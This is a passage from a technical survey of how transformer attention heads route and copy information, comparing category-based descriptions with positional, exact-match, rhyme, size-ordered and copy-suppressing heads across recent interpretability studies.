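The heads seem to write something more specific than a category. Sharma and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into another that had the same items in a different order. This raised the logits of both the source prompt's answer and the item that now stood in that answer's old position. The heads may therefore write both an item's identity and its place in the list. Sharma and colleagues call this result somewhat inconclusive, because the patched output of an earlier filter head could also pass the request to a later one.

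### Finding category directions inside a head

A filter head may use only a small part of its query to select fruit. When Sharma and colleagues transferred only selected rank-one components of the filter heads' routing matrices, without the averaging step, the patch still succeeded in 76.6 percent of cases. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such components for a chosen category without training.

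Their method compares pairs of queries and keys that match in some respect with pairs that don't. Let $q$ be a query and $k$ a key, both column vectors, so that $qk^T$ is a matrix of all the products between their coordinates. Averaging over many pairs gives

$$C^+ = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{match}\,], \qquad C^- = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{no match}\,], \qquad \Delta C = C^+ - C^-$$

Whatever the two sets of pairs have in common cancels in the subtraction. This only isolates the category if the sets are alike in other respects, such as the position of the items. Lee and colleagues call these averages covariances, informally, since they don't subtract the means of $q$ and $k$ first. A singular value decomposition then splits the difference into rank-one pieces:

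$$\Delta C = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction among the queries, and $v_i$ is the corresponding direction among the keys. The estimated rank is the number of pieces needed to capture 99 percent of the sum of squared entries.

Lee and colleagues first tried this method on single attention heads they trained on artificial data with two hidden variables of known dimension. The method recovered both dimensions as long as the head had room for both variables together. Otherwise, the head packed them into overlapping directions and the estimates no longer matched the true values.

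They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They built 2,000 prompts, each listing at least five items from each of several categories and ending with a requested category. They kept the three heads that had the highest ratio of attention on the requested items to attention on the rest. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, $\Delta C$ had rank 1 in every case.

This sounds like strong support for a category table, but the design of the experiment makes rank 1 likely. In prompts that all request fruit, if the query varies independently of the keys, the formula reduces to

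$$\Delta C_{\text{fruit}} = \bar{q}\,(\bar{k}_{\text{fruit}} - \bar{k}_{\text{other}})^T$$

where the bars denote averages. Such a product always has rank 1, so the result identifies only a direction that separates the average fruit from the average non-fruit. It leaves open whether "apple" and "pear" have similar keys.

Plots of the individual keys provide better evidence on that point. When Lee and colleagues projected the keys and queries onto the five directions, each category formed its own cluster, and the query clusters were arranged in the same way as the key clusters. With 13 categories, the keys still formed clear clusters, and related categories such as cities, states and countries lay near each other.

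The most direct test changes the keys. Suppose the prompt requests a fruit, and take one fruit and one animal from the list. If $P$ projects onto the span of the five key directions, the new keys are

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{fruit}} = k_{\text{fruit}} + P\,(k_{\text{animal}} - k_{\text{fruit}}), \qquad \tilde{k}_{\text{animal}} = k_{\text{animal}} + P\,(k_{\text{fruit}} - k_{\text{animal}})$$

This swaps the category coordinates of the two items and leaves the rest of each key unchanged. If category alone determined where the head attends, the attention on the fruit would move to the animal. In 1,000 test prompts, attention moved that way, much more than when Lee and colleagues swapped five random dimensions. But some of it stayed on the original item, and they suggest the keys contain other features that their method didn't capture. These could include differences between members of a category,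 which a category table would not show.

The method also depends on the categories chosen beforehand. It can show that a head has a direction for fruits, but it doesn't test whether "fruits" is a better grouping than "food" or some set of words with no familiar name.

### A model whose categories belong to the tokens alone

Chen and colleagues trained a small multiplication model that is a useful comparison because a number's class in it never depends on context. For example, 3 and 6 belong to the same class in every prompt. Each input consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an equals sign, and the model makes its prediction at the equals sign.

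The routing in this model is simple enough to write out. The query always comes from the equals sign and there is only one layer, so, leaving position aside, a head has one fixed score $s$ for each number. Chen and colleagues found that the equals sign pays negligible attention to itself. The weight on $a$ is therefore

$$A_a = \frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)} + e^{s(b)}}$$

If $s$ depended only on the class, eight scores would determine the attention pattern for all 165 × 165 = 27,225 inputs. As a made-up example, suppose the class of 3 and 6 scores 2, and the class of 2 and 7 scores 0. Then the weights on 3 in "3 × 7" and on 6 in "6 × 2" are both 0.88. Eight scores can produce the blocks in the class-sensitive head's attention, but not the finer patterns in the other three heads.

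Chen and colleagues trained more models with other random starting points and three other moduli (113, 143 and 154). The individual attention values varied, but the coarse blocks remained. The models for 113 add little evidence for this, since 113 is prime and its only classes are zero and everything else.

The content part of the class-sensitive head acts roughly as a projection, which keeps a few directions of the input and discards the others. Chen and colleagues found that it aligns with the embeddings of a class along about as many directions as the class has important frequencies, the periodic functions that describe most of its embeddings. There were about eight such directions for the largest class and seven for the class of 3 and 6. A periodic function takes different values for different members of a class, so the content part can pass on information about the exact number even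 though the routing mostly reflects the number's class.

The blocks show that a head can learn to route by class, but the task doesn't require it to. Chen and colleagues also trained a network without attention, which received the two embeddings side by side. It performed equally well and learned to generalise sooner.

### Categories that the text assigns

Filter heads lose most of their influence if the question comes before the list. In Llama, moving a query between two such prompts almost never changed the answer, and in Gemma it succeeded in 5.5 percent of cases. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model can now check each item as it processes it and store a flag in the item's vectors if it matches, so that at the end it only has to find the flag.

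They tested this by again replacing each item's vectors with ones from an unrelated text. Accuracy fell to 46.1 percent, compared with 96.1 percent when the question came last. They also planted a flag on a wrong item by giving it vectors from a prompt that had requested its category, while giving every other item vectors from a prompt whose request it didn't fit. In the same test, they replaced the vectors at the last two tokens with ones from a prompt that made a different request. When they did this in early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the item with the planted flag, regardless of both requests. With the question last, planting a flag had little effect.

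Here the useful category is "matches the request", and "Peach" belongs to it in one prompt but not in another. The model still partly uses the other method. In Llama, a query from a prompt with the question first worked in 39.8 percent of prompts with the question last, so the query carries some information about the request in both formats.

Lee and colleagues found other routing directions that depend on context when they applied their method to binding, the problem of keeping track of which things in a text belong together. In each prompt, they listed nine objects and the lettered box that held each one, such as "the jam is in box Z", and then asked for the box with the jam. To answer, a head has to attend to the "Z", but nothing about the letter connects it with jam. Earlier work had identified two ways models make this connection. They can use the order of the pairs, looking for the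 second box if the jam came second, or they can use the identity of the object.

To isolate order, Lee and colleagues kept the objects and question the same and shuffled the pairs, then compared the box in the matching position with the other boxes. To isolate identity, they made a copy of each prompt with the jam replaced by another object, such as a pen, and compared keys for the box that held the jam in the original with keys for the same box in the copy. In the nine heads that most reliably attended to the correct box, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. These numbers levelled off as the researchers included more objects.

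Swapping either the order coordinates or the identity coordinates of two boxes alone moved some of the attention from one box to the other. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had negligible effects. Order resembles a category in that "second pair" is a group with its own region of key space. But no list of tokens can define that group, because "Z" may come second in one prompt and seventh in the next. Identity is also a poor candidate for a small category table, because it has to distinguish individual objects.

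Lee and colleagues used the same directions to measure how much of a particular attention score they explain. A score is linear in the query, so they split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and multiplied each by the key. In one example, identity contributed more than order, although it also had more dimensions. The remainder accounted for part of the scores, so order and identity together don't fully predict the attention.

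### One routing direction for four options

The heads that choose an answer in multiple-choice questions need even less information to route. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option. They selected questions that the models answered correctly after the neutral sentence but wrongly after the persuasive passage. Then, one component at a time, they replaced its output in the persuasive run with its output from the neutral run. In Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the recovery of the correct answer. The strongest in Llama-3 was head 24 of layer 17.

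This head's content part copies the identity of whichever option the head attends to. Sun and colleagues averaged the vectors at each option's tokens and multiplied each average by the head's content matrix. The result for each option had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's output when the model chooses that option, and a much lower similarity with its output when the model chooses another. A persuasive passage can therefore change the answer by moving the head's attention.

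Pattern-only patching supports this. Restoring only the attention pattern from the neutral run raised the probability of the correct option by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for restoring the head's whole output. But in Li, Khargonekar and Shen's experiments on Pythia-410M, the content patch usually did better than the pattern patch. Whether pattern or content matters more appears to depend on the task and the head.

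Sun and colleagues next looked for the simplest description of the routing. They approximated the attention score with a single query direction $u_q$ and a single key direction $u_k$:

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q^T x_i)\,(u_q^T W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^T x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the final token, $x_j$ is the residual stream at an option token, and $W_{QK}$ includes the usual scaling. The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product was positive in the prompts tested. The third factor is a single number for each option, and the option with the highest number gets the most attention.

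To test whether this number controls the choice, they removed the $u_k$ component from the head's keys and added a chosen amount back at the token that ends one option. Larger amounts made the models select that option more often, whichever of the four it was. Adding random orthogonal vectors to the keys, or adding the feature to the values instead, had negligible effects.

A single number per option is simpler than a table of categories, but the number isn't a property of the token. Sun and colleagues measured it at the line break that ends each option, and a table over the vocabulary has only one entry for a line break. Such a table might predict that the head attends to the ends of options, but not which option it selects.

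Earlier heads carry information from the persuasive passage that affects the routing number. Sun and colleagues replaced the passage's keywords, such as "Nigeria" in an argument for that answer, with anonymous substitutes. They then copied the outputs of individual attention layers at the option tokens between the original and anonymised runs. For a few layers before the selecting heads, this changed both the routing number and the answer. When they held the selecting heads' attention patterns fixed, the effect on the answer largely disappeared. The earlier heads attend to the keywords and adjacent punctuation, so a word elsewhere in the prompt can change the routing number at a line break.

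## When does a category say too little about where a head looks?

A table of token categories, however fine, cannot describe a head that always attends to the previous token, because almost any token can be in that position. Other heads attend to an exact repeat, a rhyme or the largest number in a list, and a category table leaves out different information in each case.

### Attention by position

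Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, defined two extremes. Keep the destination fixed and shuffle the source vectors among the earlier positions. The head acts positionally on that text if the score at each position stays the same, and symbolically if each vector keeps its score wherever it lands. A head can do both at once only if it attends evenly to all the sources. To see why, write $L(x, j)$ for the score of vector $x$ at position $j$, and take any two source positions, 1 and 2:

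$$L(x_1, 1) = L(x_2, 1) = L(x_2, 2)$$

The left equality follows from positional behaviour and the right one from symbolic behaviour, so both positions have the same score. Urrutia and colleagues also proved that a head that nearly satisfies both definitions must have nearly equal scores.

A table over tokens gives a token the same score at every position, so it can only describe symbolic attention, which depends on token identity rather than position. The table that best fits a previous-token head across many texts has constant rows, so it predicts that the head attends equally to every position.

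In some heads, the destination token determines how far back the head looks. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on sequences of numbers and letters. Each number means "step back this many positions", and the model has to follow these steps until it reaches a letter. At a "2", a trained head attends two positions back, whatever token is there, and the layer copies that token only if it is a letter. A table with a row for each number and a column for each distance would describe this routing. The source token's category (letter or number) affects only what the layer copies.

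They also showed how one head can do this with rotary position embeddings. All the keys point in the same direction, and each number's query points in a direction that the rotation lines up with the keys only at the right distance. The keys and queries in one layer of the trained model were arranged similarly.

### Where the attention of one model goes

Position also explains much of a large model's attention when it reads ordinary prose. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open model, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For every head and reading position, Oskin sorted the attention by where the attended token was.

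The census leaves out attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a head's attention when no other token is useful. Oskin's definition of a sink covers the beginning-of-text marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token with more than 5 percent of a passage's attention. Sinks received 60 percent of all attention, so the shares below cover only the other 40 percent. The right-hand column follows from Oskin's definition of each group, since the census did not test categories.

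| Attended token | Share | Could a category table describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% | No, it depends on position |
| The previous token | 8.1% | No, it depends on position |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% | Only the choice within the band |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% | Only the choice within the band |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% | Only the choice within the band |
| Content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% | Partly, if any content token will do |
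| Function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% | Yes, apart from the distance |
| Numbers and format tokens | 3.2% | Yes |
| Start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% | Partly, through the punctuation before it |
| Token after an earlier occurrence of the current one (induction) | 3.4% | No, it needs an exact or contextual match |
| Earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% | No, it needs an exact match |
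| Matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% | Partly, but not which one matches |

The local groups add up to 52.5 percent. A head may well choose among the last eight tokens by category, but we can't tell from the census, which sorts them by distance. Only the far function tokens (such as commas and articles) and the numbers and format tokens are defined mainly by kind. Together they make up 20.5 percent. Few heads fit a single row of the table. For the median head, the largest named operation accounts for only 23 percent of attention outside the sinks.

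To identify what these operations do, Oskin took the 16 heads that carried most of an operation and turned their attention into rules for guessing the next token, such as "copy whatever followed the current token in the stretch these heads attend to". Oskin added each rule to a simple forecaster based on word statistics and measured how much more often the forecaster then matched Mistral's top prediction. Oskin ablated no heads for this purpose, and a share of attention does not measure causal effect.

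A rule built from heads that read far content tokens raised agreement by about 1.6 percentage points. The rule for far function tokens raised it by at most 0.14 points, less than any of the rules that ignored attention. Attention to far function tokens, the largest share that a category table could describe, therefore seems to carry very little information, and Oskin compares it to the sinks. However, the test only measures direct help with the next token. The rules for the current and previous tokens also added almost nothing, yet attention to those tokens may gather information that later layers use.

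A head's attention can also matter when the head takes no information from the tokens it attends to. In the two layers where Oskin reported the comparison, spreading the heads' attention to sinks evenly over the last 64 tokens hurt predictions more than removing the heads altogether.

### Matching the same token

A duplicate-token head attends from the second "doctor" in a text to the first, while an induction head would attend to the token after the first "doctor". The duplicate-token head can work in the first layer because both copies of a token start with the same embedding.

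In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for such heads in GPT-2 small using 100 sentence frames. Each frame had three versions: one repeated a content word, one replaced the repeat with a synonym, and one repeated nothing. When a word was repeated, four heads gave its first occurrence at least 50 times as much attention as they gave a random earlier token in the version without repetition.

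If "doctor" and "physician" shared a category, a category table would predict about the same attention for the synonym as for the repeat. In the first layer, the synonym received 1 percent as much attention as the repeat in head 5 and 8 percent as much in head 1. In head 11 of the second layer it received 29 percent, so even there the two words were far from interchangeable. Balogh also found that false alarms became gradually rarer as the distance between two tokens' embeddings grew, whereas a category table has a sharp boundary.

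After a further control, Balogh reinterpreted the fourth candidate, head 0 of the fourth layer, as simply attending to all the earlier text. The control used texts of 200 tokens, varied the number of different tokens in them, and tested words that had not yet appeared. A response counted as a false alarm if the head still gave the earlier text more than 0.1 of its attention. The two first-layer heads had false-alarm rates of at most 4 percent, even with 180 different tokens. The fourth candidate had a rate of 100 percent throughout, as did ordinary comparison heads.

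The second-layer head went from 63 percent with five different tokens to 100 percent with 50. Balogh likens the head to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item is in a set and gives more false alarms as the set grows. The fitted curve matches almost perfectly, but it is based on only five data points, three of them at 100 percent. All this evidence is behavioural, because Balogh did not analyse the heads' routing matrices.

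A category table with a single bonus $\beta$ for identical tokens would describe the two first-layer heads fairly well. It would not be enough for induction heads in Mistral-7B, because their attention also depends on the length of the match. Suppose a text contains "the old man sat" and later "a man came", and the current words are "the old man". Then "sat" follows a three-token match, while "came" follows a match of only one token, "man". Oskin compared the attention on such tokens with each head's average attention at the same distance. Over all heads, a token received 1.7 times the average after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a longer match. In one head of layer 18, it received 21 times the average after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match.

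The heads that read distant content tokens also have to select among several earlier occurrences of the same word. Oskin tried to reproduce this selection from the text alone. One method picked the occurrence with the longest run of identical preceding tokens, and another did the same with 256 word classes instead of exact tokens. These and two other methods improved the forecasts by 0.83 to 0.96 points, compared with about 1.6 for the heads' own selection. Grouping the context into classes therefore made little difference, and both versions missed something the heads respond to. In one example, the heads continued "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

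Over very long distances, models seem to retrieve text only when the question uses its exact words. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long text next to an identifying word, and added three similar codes as decoys. The questions asked for the code either by that word or by a description that shared no content word with it. Llama-3.1-70B answered 98.8 percent of the descriptive questions when the code was 1,000 tokens back. At 128,000 tokens it answered none of 82, though it still answered 77 of 82 questions that used the exact word. A question about "the pet" would thus fail to retrieve a distant passage about "the cat". These results are for the whole model and don't isolate its routing, but they suggest that category matching like that of the filter heads, which was found in short lists, may not extend to very long texts.

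### Turning an exact match into a category match

The same attention weights can match tokens literally or by category, depending on the vectors they receive. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small four-layer models on literal induction with adjective-label pairs. Given "wonderful" and its label, then "wonderful" again, the model had to repeat the label. They then froze everything except the embeddings of 16 adjectives (1,024 of the model's 150,592 parameters) and trained these on a category task. In this task, the final adjective, such as "pleasant", had not appeared earlier in the prompt, and the model had to give the label paired with "wonderful" and other adjectives of the same kind.

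Accuracy on the category task rose from 36.1 to 100 percent. To locate the change, Cheng and colleagues copied internal vectors from the retrained model into the original one. Copying only the query gave 62.0 percent and copying only the source keys gave 50.6, but copying both gave 100. Copying the values left accuracy at 36.1 percent. The new embeddings therefore worked by changing which source the query matched, although the query and key matrices had stayed the same. So we can't tell from the routing matrix $W_{QK}$ alone whether a head treats tokens as interchangeable.

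In the process, the models lost some of their ability to match exact words, and their accuracy on the literal task fell from 100 to 87.4 percent. A further experiment showed when such errors occur. In it, models adapted in the same way were given an adjective that appeared earlier in the prompt, together with other adjectives of its category that had a different, wrong answer.

| Records in the prompt | Same-category records with the wrong answer | Accuracy | Exact-match bonus needed |
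|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 81.4% | above 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 55.7% | above 1.1 |
| 8 | 7 | 35.0% | above 1.9 |
| 16 | 15 | 20.8% | above 2.7 |
| 16 | 1 | 79.8% | above 0 |

The last column comes from a simplified calculation. It assumes that all records of the right category get the same score, except for a bonus $\beta$ for the exact match, and that the model gives the answer with more attention. The $M$ wrong records share one answer, so their attention adds up, and the model is right only if $e^{\beta} > M$, or $\beta > \ln M$. A small preference for the exact word is therefore enough against one wrong record but not against 15. The figures are averages over three training runs and vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 14 points in the 20.8 percent case.

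Length alone doesn't explain the decline, since accuracy was 100 percent both with 15 other records from different categories and when the same-category records had the right answer. Exchanging vectors between prompts showed that the failure was in the routing. When Cheng and colleagues gave the 15 conflicting records the keys of records from other categories, accuracy returned to 100 percent, while exchanging their values left it at 21.0 percent.

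Context can settle such a competition if it reaches the key. In another experiment, a person's name stood a few tokens before each record, and the model had to choose the record with the right person and category. Cheng and colleagues gave a construction that does this. The score is $\beta$ for a matching person plus $\beta$ for a matching category, so with two people and two categories the right record receives

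$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta} + 2e^{\beta} + 1} = \left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 1}\right)^2$$

For $\beta = 3$ this is 0.91. The trained models were 100 percent accurate when the layer that prepared the keys had access to the name, and about 50 percent accurate when it didn't. When that access was blocked, restoring the original key brought accuracy back to 100 percent, but restoring the original value did not. A table of word categories would describe only half of this score, because the other half depends on the person.

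### Rhyme in the routing part, copying in the content part

Induction heads in trained language models sometimes match on a shared property instead of a shared token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for examining what a head does across many texts, with examples from the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The text has no earlier "gleam", so this can't be an exact match.

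To see what produces the attention, Luger and colleagues approximate each residual vector as a sum of features. The score then splits into one contribution for each pair of features. If $f_a$ are the destination's features and $g_b$ the source's, each scaled by how active it is, then

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a,b} f_a^T\, W_{QK}\, g_b$$

where $d$ is the head dimension. They split up the head's output in a similar way, into pairs of a feature at the attended token and a feature that the head writes. The strongest pairs look like this:

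| | Literal induction head | Rhyme head |
|---|---|---|
| Destination feature (routing) | Current token is X | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Source feature (routing) | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| Source feature (content) | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| Written feature (content) | Predict Y | Predict a line break |

The two heads differ in routing but have the same kind of content part. In the rhyme head, routing treats "dream" and "gleam" as alike, so a table with one row for each sound might describe it well. But the table's columns would have to be the sounds of the words before the line breaks, because the head always attends to a line break.

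The content part apparently copies whatever token the head attends to, so grouping tokens by sound suits the routing part but not the content part. The evidence for copying is weaker than the evidence for rhyme, because a content part that always wrote a line break would produce the same result in this example. The head also performs ordinary induction in the same text, attending from "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", which makes general copying more plausible. Luger and colleagues didn't report an intervention on either part.

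They found other induction heads that match a word with its translation or antonym, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle". Induction heads in early layers tended to match exact tokens, and those in middle layers matched more loosely.

The categories "country" and "city" are too coarse to describe another middle-layer head, which compares places. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A table that grouped all cities together would predict no preference among them. Giving each country's cities their own category would work better, and the lowest scores would be where country and city match. After subtracting the averages over countries and cities,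 the head's query for a country had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities.

This rule explains only part of the head's attention in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had attended to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For this head, "a" was in effect a Zambian token, but no list of vocabulary categories would classify it that way.

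### Attention that rises with size

Routing can follow a simple rule without grouping tokens. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

The routing scores barely depend on the destination token. After the usual scaling, they rise by an average of 1.236 each time the source number increases by one, so a number receives about $e^{1.236} = 3.44$ times as much attention as the next smaller number. In the list "41, 40, 40, 40", the 41 gets $3.44/(3.44 + 3) = 0.53$ of the attention, more than the three 40s together. This is enough to produce the right answer, because the content part copies the attended number for all but the smallest values.

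The routing matrix is very nearly rank one. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. One number per source token therefore describes it almost completely, but these numbers vary gradually rather than clustering around a few values.

A category table would still look excellent by the measure of variance explained. Suppose the scores rise evenly and we sort the 64 numbers into eight groups of eight, from 0–7 up to 56–63. The share of variance that the table explains is

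$$1 - \frac{8^2 - 1}{64^2 - 1} = 0.985$$

But the table gives 40 and 41 the same score. In about 21 percent of random lists of four, the largest number shares its group with a different number from the list, so the table doesn't show which should get more attention. A summary that explains 98.5 percent of the variance could therefore fail on about a fifth of the inputs.

Gross and colleagues used the structure of these models to prove lower bounds on their accuracy, calculated from the weights. The most direct proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. The others need less computation because they assume the worst case for whatever they leave unchecked.

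| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the routing, content and direct path separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the order of the routing scores | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the routing matrix by a low-rank one | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |

Once the paths are separated, it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all such lists made from the numbers in a longer list, it is right on the longer list too. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

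Given the order of the scores, a number well below the largest gets very little attention, so the proof doesn't have to check each such number separately. Instead, it assumes the head writes the most harmful output any of them could produce. This saves another factor of 16, but the pessimistic assumption lowers the proven accuracy to 70.2 percent.

The low-rank approximation saved no operations in models this small, but its accuracy still mattered. Proofs that relied on a rank-one routing matrix gave better bounds for models whose matrix was closer to rank one. The relationship was moderate, with an $R^2$ of 0.41 in the clearest case.

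Gross and colleagues couldn't find a similar shortcut for the content matrix, which is close to an identity matrix, so they had to multiply it out in full. They also tried replacing the embedding, query and key matrices with separate rank-one approximations. Each approximation had a small error, but the worst-case errors multiplied and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. So even with good summaries of individual parts, we may learn little about the whole model unless we also know how their errors combine.

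### Several jobs in one head

A table made for one task can also miss most of what a head does. Earlier work identified an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at its attention across many texts and found two other behaviours. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

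They projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the directions in which each varies most. In each projection, the vectors for years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters. This makes it unlikely that the three behaviours are one, although Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. A category table could give each behaviour its own block, but it would also need to take position into account. Otherwise, it would give every earlier "1" the same score as the one that belongs to the year.

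Categories can have unexpected limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. "1 followed by three digits" seems the natural description because the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. Neither the head's attention patterns nor the feature pairs for individual examples had revealed the cutoff at 1986.

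Another head's apparently separate jobs may be a single job. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts in which it was most active contained such a question. The head also handled sentiment labels and dialogue between two speakers, and its vectors formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. In each example that Luger and colleagues examined, its content part copied what it read, while its routing part matched "content marked as relevant" with "about to produce that content". Many of the features for relevant content were almost orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together, so the head may use a single category for all of them. This is Luger and colleagues' best guess, but they have no description of "relevant" precise enough to test on new examples.

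## How much of a token's identity does the content part carry?

A head that attends to "cat" might raise the probability of "cat" itself, of nouns in general, or of "chat", the French translation. Grouping tokens by category loses the most information when a head passes on the exact token.

### The eigenvalue test for copying

Copying is the easiest kind of content to look for automatically, because a copying head maps each token to itself. Elhage and colleagues wanted a single statistic that would identify such heads. They used the eigenvectors of the content matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which are the combinations of tokens that the matrix only rescales:

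$$M v = \lambda v$$

If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is real and positive, reading the combination $v$ raises the logits of that same combination. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, so it describes two opposing sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. Roughly, reading a token from one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other.

A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, so a head is unlikely to have mostly positive eigenvalues by chance. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the matrices. The test also takes little compute, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $M$ are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which in GPT-2 small is a 64 × 64 matrix.

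However, positive eigenvalues don't prove that each token promotes itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and invented numbers, where each column is the token read and each row is the token promoted, with "cat" first and "dog" second:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reading "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" by 1 and raises that of "dog" by 3, even though both eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are positive. This is possible because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), are not at right angles. The eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries (here −1 + 4 = 3), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that, on average, reading a token raises its own logit.

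The test also doesn't distinguish copying a token from copying its category. Suppose a head reads "cat", "dog", "cats" or "dogs" and passes on only whether the word is plural. Reading a singular noun adds 1 to the logits of both singular nouns and subtracts 1 from those of both plurals, and reading a plural does the reverse. This matrix has eigenvalues 4, 0, 0 and 0, while a perfect copier of the four words has 1, 1, 1 and 1. Neither has a negative eigenvalue, but only the perfect copier distinguishes "cat" from "dog". Elhage and colleagues doubted that copying has a single right definition because of heads that copy gender, plurality and tense.

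They considered two alternatives. The first was to look directly at the diagonal of $M$, where the entries were mostly positive, as expected. The second was to count how often the logit a token raises most is its own, or how often its own is at least among the few it raises most. The second is more useful here because a head that copies only a category fails this test, since it raises a token's own logit no more than those of the other tokens in the category.

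Even ranking can miss some copying, because a head can copy a name by promoting a different token from the one it read. Tokenizers often have a single token for a name with a space before it, such as " Ralph", but split the same name into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

### How often the copied token comes first

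Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, applied the ranking measure to an induction head in a masked diffusion language model. Instead of predicting the next token, such a model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the context on both sides. Their models had only attention layers, each with 16 heads of 32 dimensions. To test induction, they repeated a sequence of 256 random tokens, hid some tokens in one copy and had the model recover them from the other.

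They passed token embeddings through the content part of one representative induction head and then through the unembedding. For a random sample of 26 tokens, the result showed a clear diagonal, meaning that reading a token tended to raise that token's logit. Over the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, though, a token's own logit was the highest for only about one token in five.

The two results are compatible. The sample ranks each token against 25 others, while the full vocabulary includes every spelling variant and inflected form of the same word. One in five is also far above the chance rate of one in 50,000. To interpret the figure further, we would need to know which tokens came first in the other cases. If they were mostly variants, such as "Cat" for "cat", the head would be copying words, whereas unrelated tokens would be errors.

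A head doesn't have to get the token right alone, because the heads' outputs add up. Each of the two-layer models that Catruna and Radoi analysed had four induction heads. For illustration, suppose each of four heads adds 2 to the logit of the right token and 3 to a different wrong one. No head ranks the right token first, but together they give it 8, against 3 for each wrong token. So a head's content part can carry enough identity for the model to copy exactly, even if it does badly when we rank its outputs in isolation.

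### A head that suppresses the token it reads

Some heads lower the probability of the tokens they attend to. *Copy Suppression* analyses one such head, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, counting from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model wrongly predict a second "love". L10H7 attends from "and" to "love" because the model is about to predict that word. Its content part then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

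The paper passes the embeddings through the first MLP, treats the output as the effective embedding, and uses it to compute the head's content matrix. A token's diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5 percent of its column for 98.86 percent. The weights therefore predict that the head suppresses almost any token it reads.

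The 78.24 percent figure from real text is a check on this prediction. It is only slightly lower than 84.70 percent, even though the vector at a source token in real text also holds information about the preceding words. Neither figure is directly comparable with Catruna and Radoi's one in five, because they required the token to rank first, not just in the top ten.

The routing part is just as specific, but it matches a token in the text with the token the model is about to predict, not with the current token. With each token's unembedding vector as the query, that same token had the highest score in the row for 95.72 percent of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker with the current token's embedding as the query.

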